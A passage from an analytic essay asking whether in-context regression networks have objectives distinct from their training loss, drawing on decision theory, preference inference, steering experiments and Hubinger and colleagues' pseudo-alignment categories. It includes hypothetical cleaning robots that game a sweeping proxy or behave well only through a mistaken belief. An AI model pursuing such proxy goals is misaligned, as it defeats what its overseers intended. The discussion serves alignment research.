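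Rubin started with a set of actions and a rule that selects acceptable ones, including random mixtures of actions. Every set of one, two or three actions must contain an acceptable choice. Removing options that the person wouldn't have chosen must leave the choice unchanged, and someone who faces one of several problems at random must choose in each independently. With two technical conditions, these requirements imply a utility function for each known state of the world. A further condition, equivalent to Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, extends this to cases where the person doesn't know the state. (Roughly, someone who would prefer an action in every possible state should also prefer it without knowing the state.) The overall utility is then a weighted sum,

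$$U = \sum_i c_i U_i, \qquad c_i = \pi_i a_i,$$

where $U_i$ is the utility function for state $i$.

The weights $c_i$ need not be probabilities. Multiplying $U_i$ by a positive number $a_i$ doesn't change any choice in a known state, so we can't infer the scale of utility in that state from those choices. Even if each state has a probability $\pi_i$, choices under uncertainty depend on $\pi_i$ and $a_i$ only through their product $\pi_i a_i$. Wechsler reports Rubin's analogy with group decisions, in which combining states is formally like combining people, whose utilities have no common scale.

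In the regression task, the states are the possible hidden tasks. Consider the ridge network again, with its penalty of 1 and tasks that now have variance 9. One account is that the network has a mistaken prior, with variance 1, and counts squared errors on all tasks equally. Another is that it has the correct prior, with variance 9, but multiplies each squared error by an importance weight that depends on the hidden task $w_*$:

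$$a(w_*) = e^{-4w_*^2/9}.$$

Multiplying this weight by the variance-9 Gaussian gives a multiple of the variance-1 Gaussian. On the second account, an error on a task with hidden weight 3 counts about 55 times less than the same error on a task with hidden weight 0. The two accounts give the same prediction for every prompt, because the examples in the prompt multiply the variance-1 Gaussian and the weighted variance-9 Gaussian by the same likelihood.

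This matters for the objector because the base objective weights errors on all tasks equally. The network therefore still has the base objective under the mistaken-prior account, but has a different one under the unequal-weights account.

However, Rubin's result shows only that weak conditions fail to separate probability from utility, and Rubin noted that one can add an assumption that separates them. The usual assumption is that an outcome is equally good in every state, which here means that a given error is equally bad on every task. This is true of the training loss, but premise 1 takes for granted that it is also true of the network's own criterion.

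### Asking what someone would choose under other probabilities

If ordinary choices don't contain enough information, more data may help. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) gives axioms that yield both probabilities and utilities even when a person's preferences depend on the state. It adds the preferences the person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over states, and requires their actual preferences to be consistent with these.

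For example, an umbrella is worth more to someone when it rains. If she pays a lot for one, she might think rain is likely, or she might hate getting wet. We can separate these explanations by asking what she would pay if the chance of rain were one half. Her answer shows how much she minds getting wet, and comparing it with what she actually pays shows how likely she thinks rain is.

The hypothetical distribution is arbitrary, so the 1983 system doesn't guarantee a unique set of subjective probabilities. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points this out and develops a different system that guarantees one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) instead uses a second set of preferences, over lotteries that specify both a state and a prize, and requires them to agree with the person's ordinary preferences within each state.

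We can't ask a regression network about hypothetical preferences, since its prompt is only a list of numbers. But researchers could test the two accounts by training a similar network with an extra input that gives the variance of the tasks, and then varying this input. For the prompt (1, 2), a network that counts errors equally should give 1.8 when the stated variance is 9 and 1 when the variance is 1. A network that uses the unequal weights above should give 1 when the stated variance is 9 and about 0.69 when the variance is 1.

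Training a network to output the expected squared error on the next query, without importance weights, alongside its prediction would also distinguish the two explanations. This second output should be 1.5 with the mistaken prior and 2.54 with the correct prior and unequal weights. Either experiment would require training a new network, so it would give only indirect evidence about the original one.

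### Inferring goals from behaviour

Researchers studying how to learn human preferences have reached a similar result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases, and presumably its false beliefs too. They assume that an observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, and ask whether that knowledge determines the reward function.

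Behaviour alone doesn't determine a reward function. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway.

Researchers usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. In one, the agent has no goals and its planner just contains the behaviour. In another, the agent gets a reward for doing what it actually does. Reversing both the goal and the planner in a sensible explanation also produces one of similar complexity. For example, a person who seems to want money and pursue it fairly well might instead want to be poor and be consistently bad at becoming poor.

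One weakness of the argument is that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones. They show that it would have to contain a lot of information about human biases, but this doesn't prove the conjecture, because the shortest program that produces human behaviour might need that information too. The reversed explanation is the more convincing of their examples because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

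In the regression case, we can explain the ridge network's behaviour by an error in the planner (a mistaken prior) or by a difference in the reward (unequal weights). We can't decide between these explanations from the network's predictions alone.

But researchers know more about a regression network than just its predictions, and simplicity seems more useful here. The mistaken-prior account uses a variance of 1, which was the variance in training. The unequal-weights account uses a variance of 9, which the network never encountered, along with importance weights that happen to cancel the difference. That would be a strange coincidence, so the mistaken-prior account is much more plausible. This supports the objector, but it relies on the training history and an assumption about what training usually produces. Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that we need extra assumptions to infer goals.

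### A penalty that researchers could adjust

The objector could reply that these results concern behaviour, whereas Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-objective by a system's internal workings. If one component of a network measured errors and another set the penalty, researchers could change the penalty alone. MesaNet, the language model with a built-in least-squares solver, comes close to this design because its regularizer is a separate learned quantity.

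The constructed linear-attention layer is less modular. It can only reduce squared error, as nostalgebraist objected in the comment that *Paper* quotes, so researchers can't insert another loss without also changing the optimizer.

Some evidence from language models suggests that a prior can be adjusted separately. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain statements. They placed up to 128 examples of answers from a particular persona in the prompt. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal activations, to push the answers towards or away from the persona. Their model for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona was

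$$a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the strength of the steering, $N$ is the number of examples, and the researchers fitted the other four numbers to the data. The formula's predictions for steering strengths held out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the language model's answers.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, in which the examples provide evidence and steering changes the prior by adding the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. Steering usually worked only in one layer or a few, which also fits the idea of a separate component. But the pattern held only for moderate steering strengths, and in some models steering had no clear effect. The tasks also involved personas and, in one case, sentiment labels, so they provide little direct evidence about regression.

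More fundamentally, steering separates the effect of the examples from everything else, but it doesn't separate beliefs from goals. The logarithm of Rubin's product is $\log \pi_i + \log a_i$, so a constant shift in log-odds could come from a change in probability or importance. An adjustable ridge penalty would have the same limitation. Researchers could change the penalty without changing the error term, but the penalty could still represent either a belief or a goal.

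Better evidence would come from how the rest of the network uses the penalty. Suppose researchers found that the network updated an internal estimate of the task variance from the prompt, then used that estimate both to set the penalty and to output its expected error. It would be natural to call the estimate a belief, since an engineer's concern about wear on the motor gives her no reason to change her estimate of how well a setting fits the data.

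### Adding more evidence to the prompt

Evidence is supposed to change beliefs more readily than goals. This suggests a test, which is to add examples to the prompt and see whether the network's answer approaches the right one. With $n$ examples whose inputs all equal 1 and whose targets average $\bar y$, ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives

$$w = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar y.$$

If $\bar y = 2$, the answer is 1 after one example, 1.82 after ten and 1.98 after a hundred. With the correct penalty of 1/9, the answers are 1.8, 1.98 and 1.998, so the difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.16 and then to about 0.02. The effect of a wrong starting model would shrink in the same way.

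Other differences persist. For one-dimensional examples from earlier, the table shows the correct hidden weight and the answer each method approaches as the prompt gets longer.

| Method | Correct weight | Answer in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression with an outdated penalty | 2 | 2 |
| One layer with a preconditioner for inputs of variance 1, given inputs of variance 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Pool predictor for tasks −1 and 1 | 3 | 1 |
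| Least squares that pairs every item with the next | 2 | 0.4 |

There are several problems with attributing differences that fade to beliefs and differences that persist to objectives, as the objector might.

Beliefs can also persist despite evidence. The pool predictor gives zero probability to a weight of 3, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no amount of evidence can raise that probability. Similarly, a person who is certain that a coin is fair will still believe it after a thousand straight heads. We would call her dogmatic, but we wouldn't conclude that she had stopped wanting to predict the coin's flips.

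There is also no sharp boundary between effects that fade and effects that persist. For inputs of 1, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ needs $9\lambda$ examples to predict 90% of the average target. That is nine examples for a penalty of 1 and nine million for a penalty of a million. The effect of the larger penalty would eventually fade, but it might not fade within any prompt that a real network could process.

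The test also fails in the other direction, because a difference in objectives can fade. The network with unequal importance weights gives the same answer as the ridge network on every prompt, so its difference from the correct answer disappears just as quickly. Whether a difference in the error measure fades depends on the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, least squares and least absolute error both approach the true weight. But suppose the true weight is 2, every input is 1, and the noise is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 one third of the time. The targets are then 1 and 4, with a mean of 2 and a median of 1. Least squares approaches the mean and least absolute error approaches the median, so the difference remains however many examples we add.

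Someone could even describe the choice of error measure as a belief, since minimising absolute error amounts to assuming that the noise has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. But if every part of an inner loss counts as an assumption about the data, then no inner loss could ever be evidence of a distinct objective. The objector's claim that the objectives never diverge would then be true by definition, which makes it much less interesting.

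The preconditioner is the hardest case to describe as a mistaken prior over tasks. Given many noise-free examples of the rule "double the input", a prior that allows a weight of 2 leads to a weight of 2, but the layer gives 8. A prior that excluded 2 and allowed 8 could explain this result, but it would also lead to 8 when the true weight is 8, and the layer would then give 32. So premise 4 fails here. The objector could say that the layer instead makes a false assumption about the inputs, but the network would keep this belief even though the inputs in the prompt contradict it.

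The test therefore measures how long a difference will keep causing errors, but not whether the errors come from a belief or a goal.

### Proxy, approximate and suboptimality alignment

Hubinger and colleagues classify ways a mesa-optimizer can be pseudo-aligned. In one of these, proxy alignment, it optimizes something that correlates with the base objective in training. For example, a cleaning robot might maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. This keeps floors clean until the robot gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

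In approximate alignment, the mesa-objective is roughly the same function as the base objective, with some error because the network has to represent it internally. This could happen if developers trained a network on an objective it couldn't represent exactly.

In suboptimality alignment, an optimizer has the wrong mesa-objective but behaves well because of a flaw in the optimizer itself. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans a room because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, and would stop if it learned the truth.

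The fixed preconditioner is closest to approximate alignment, because the layer stores one compromise matrix when each prompt would need its own. The fit is a bit forced, though, since the preconditioner approximates the objective only if we treat the stored matrix as part of the loss. If the layer is instead taking a step on ordinary least squares, the approximation is in its method, not its objective. The case also somewhat resembles proxy alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as a form of pre-computation that saves the mesa-optimizer work. Training sets the matrix in advance, so the layer doesn't have to invert one for each prompt. But the resemblance is only partial, because a precomputed step in a method isn't a goal, as sweeping floors would be.

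An outdated ridge penalty fits the definition of approximate alignment less well, because ridge had exactly the right minimiser on the training distribution, so there was no approximation error. If the penalty is an assumption about tasks, the network is a robustly aligned optimizer that makes a mistake, and Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as pseudo-aligned. To call it approximate alignment, we would have to say that a fixed penalty of 1 approximates a more general rule that adjusts to any distribution of tasks.

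The networks that behaved like ridge after training on a finite pool of tasks plausibly approximate the pool predictor, but their predictions differ from it even on training tasks, where pseudo-alignment requires agreement. Hubinger and colleagues note that the mesa-objective and base objective can differ on the training distribution early in training, which may describe the networks that later switched to the pool predictor.

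Wrong pairing looks more like proxy alignment. Fitting each item to the next worked on every training sequence but stops working when a user alternates inputs with targets, much as sweeping is no longer a good proxy for cleanliness when the robot can scatter dust. But the comparison depends on whose objective we use. If the base objective still scores every next item, the network's loss still ranks linear maps correctly, and only the user's objective differs.

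Only a network that takes a single gradient step on plain least squares fits suboptimality alignment well. On the prompt (1, 2), a network with a step of 0.5 gives the best answer only because it stops at a weight of 1, short of the inner loss's minimum at 2. If it took more steps, its inner loss would fall from 0.5 towards zero (with the factor of ½), but its expected error on the next query would rise from 1.5 towards 2.5. Better optimisation would make it worse at its task, just as a better understanding of dirt makes the robot stop cleaning. However, the network also gives the same answer as complete ridge regression, whose minimiser is 1, and on that description it is fully aligned on this prompt. Whether it counts as suboptimality aligned therefore depends on which loss it minimises, which is ambiguous.

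### Two reasonable verdicts

One defensible view is that these networks have distinct objectives in a thin, functional sense. Each network has a rule that turns a prompt into a loss, and on some data this loss has a different minimiser from the per-prompt expected loss. This view has the advantage of not needing a distinction between beliefs and goals, which is hard to draw. But by the same standard, an ordinary statistics program has a distinct objective if its user forgot to update the ridge penalty. Few people would find that alarming, and the word "mesa-objective" shouldn't make the same situation in a network sound worse.

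The other view is that each network has a single predictive objective and some learned assumptions. This is the more natural description of an outdated ridge penalty. It fits the network's training history and implies that supplying the correct task variance would improve the predictions. It is a less natural description of wrong pairing, because the pairing determines which errors the network reduces. One could still describe the pairing as an assumption that each item determines the next, which was true in training apart from noise. But "assumption" would then cover nearly everything that training put into the inner loss, including the choice of what to predict from what.

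The two views have different implications when a network gets better information or more computation. Correcting a false assumption should improve a network that has the right objective, but fixing a flaw in the optimizer could hurt a network that does well only because of that flaw, as happens when several gradient steps replace the single one.
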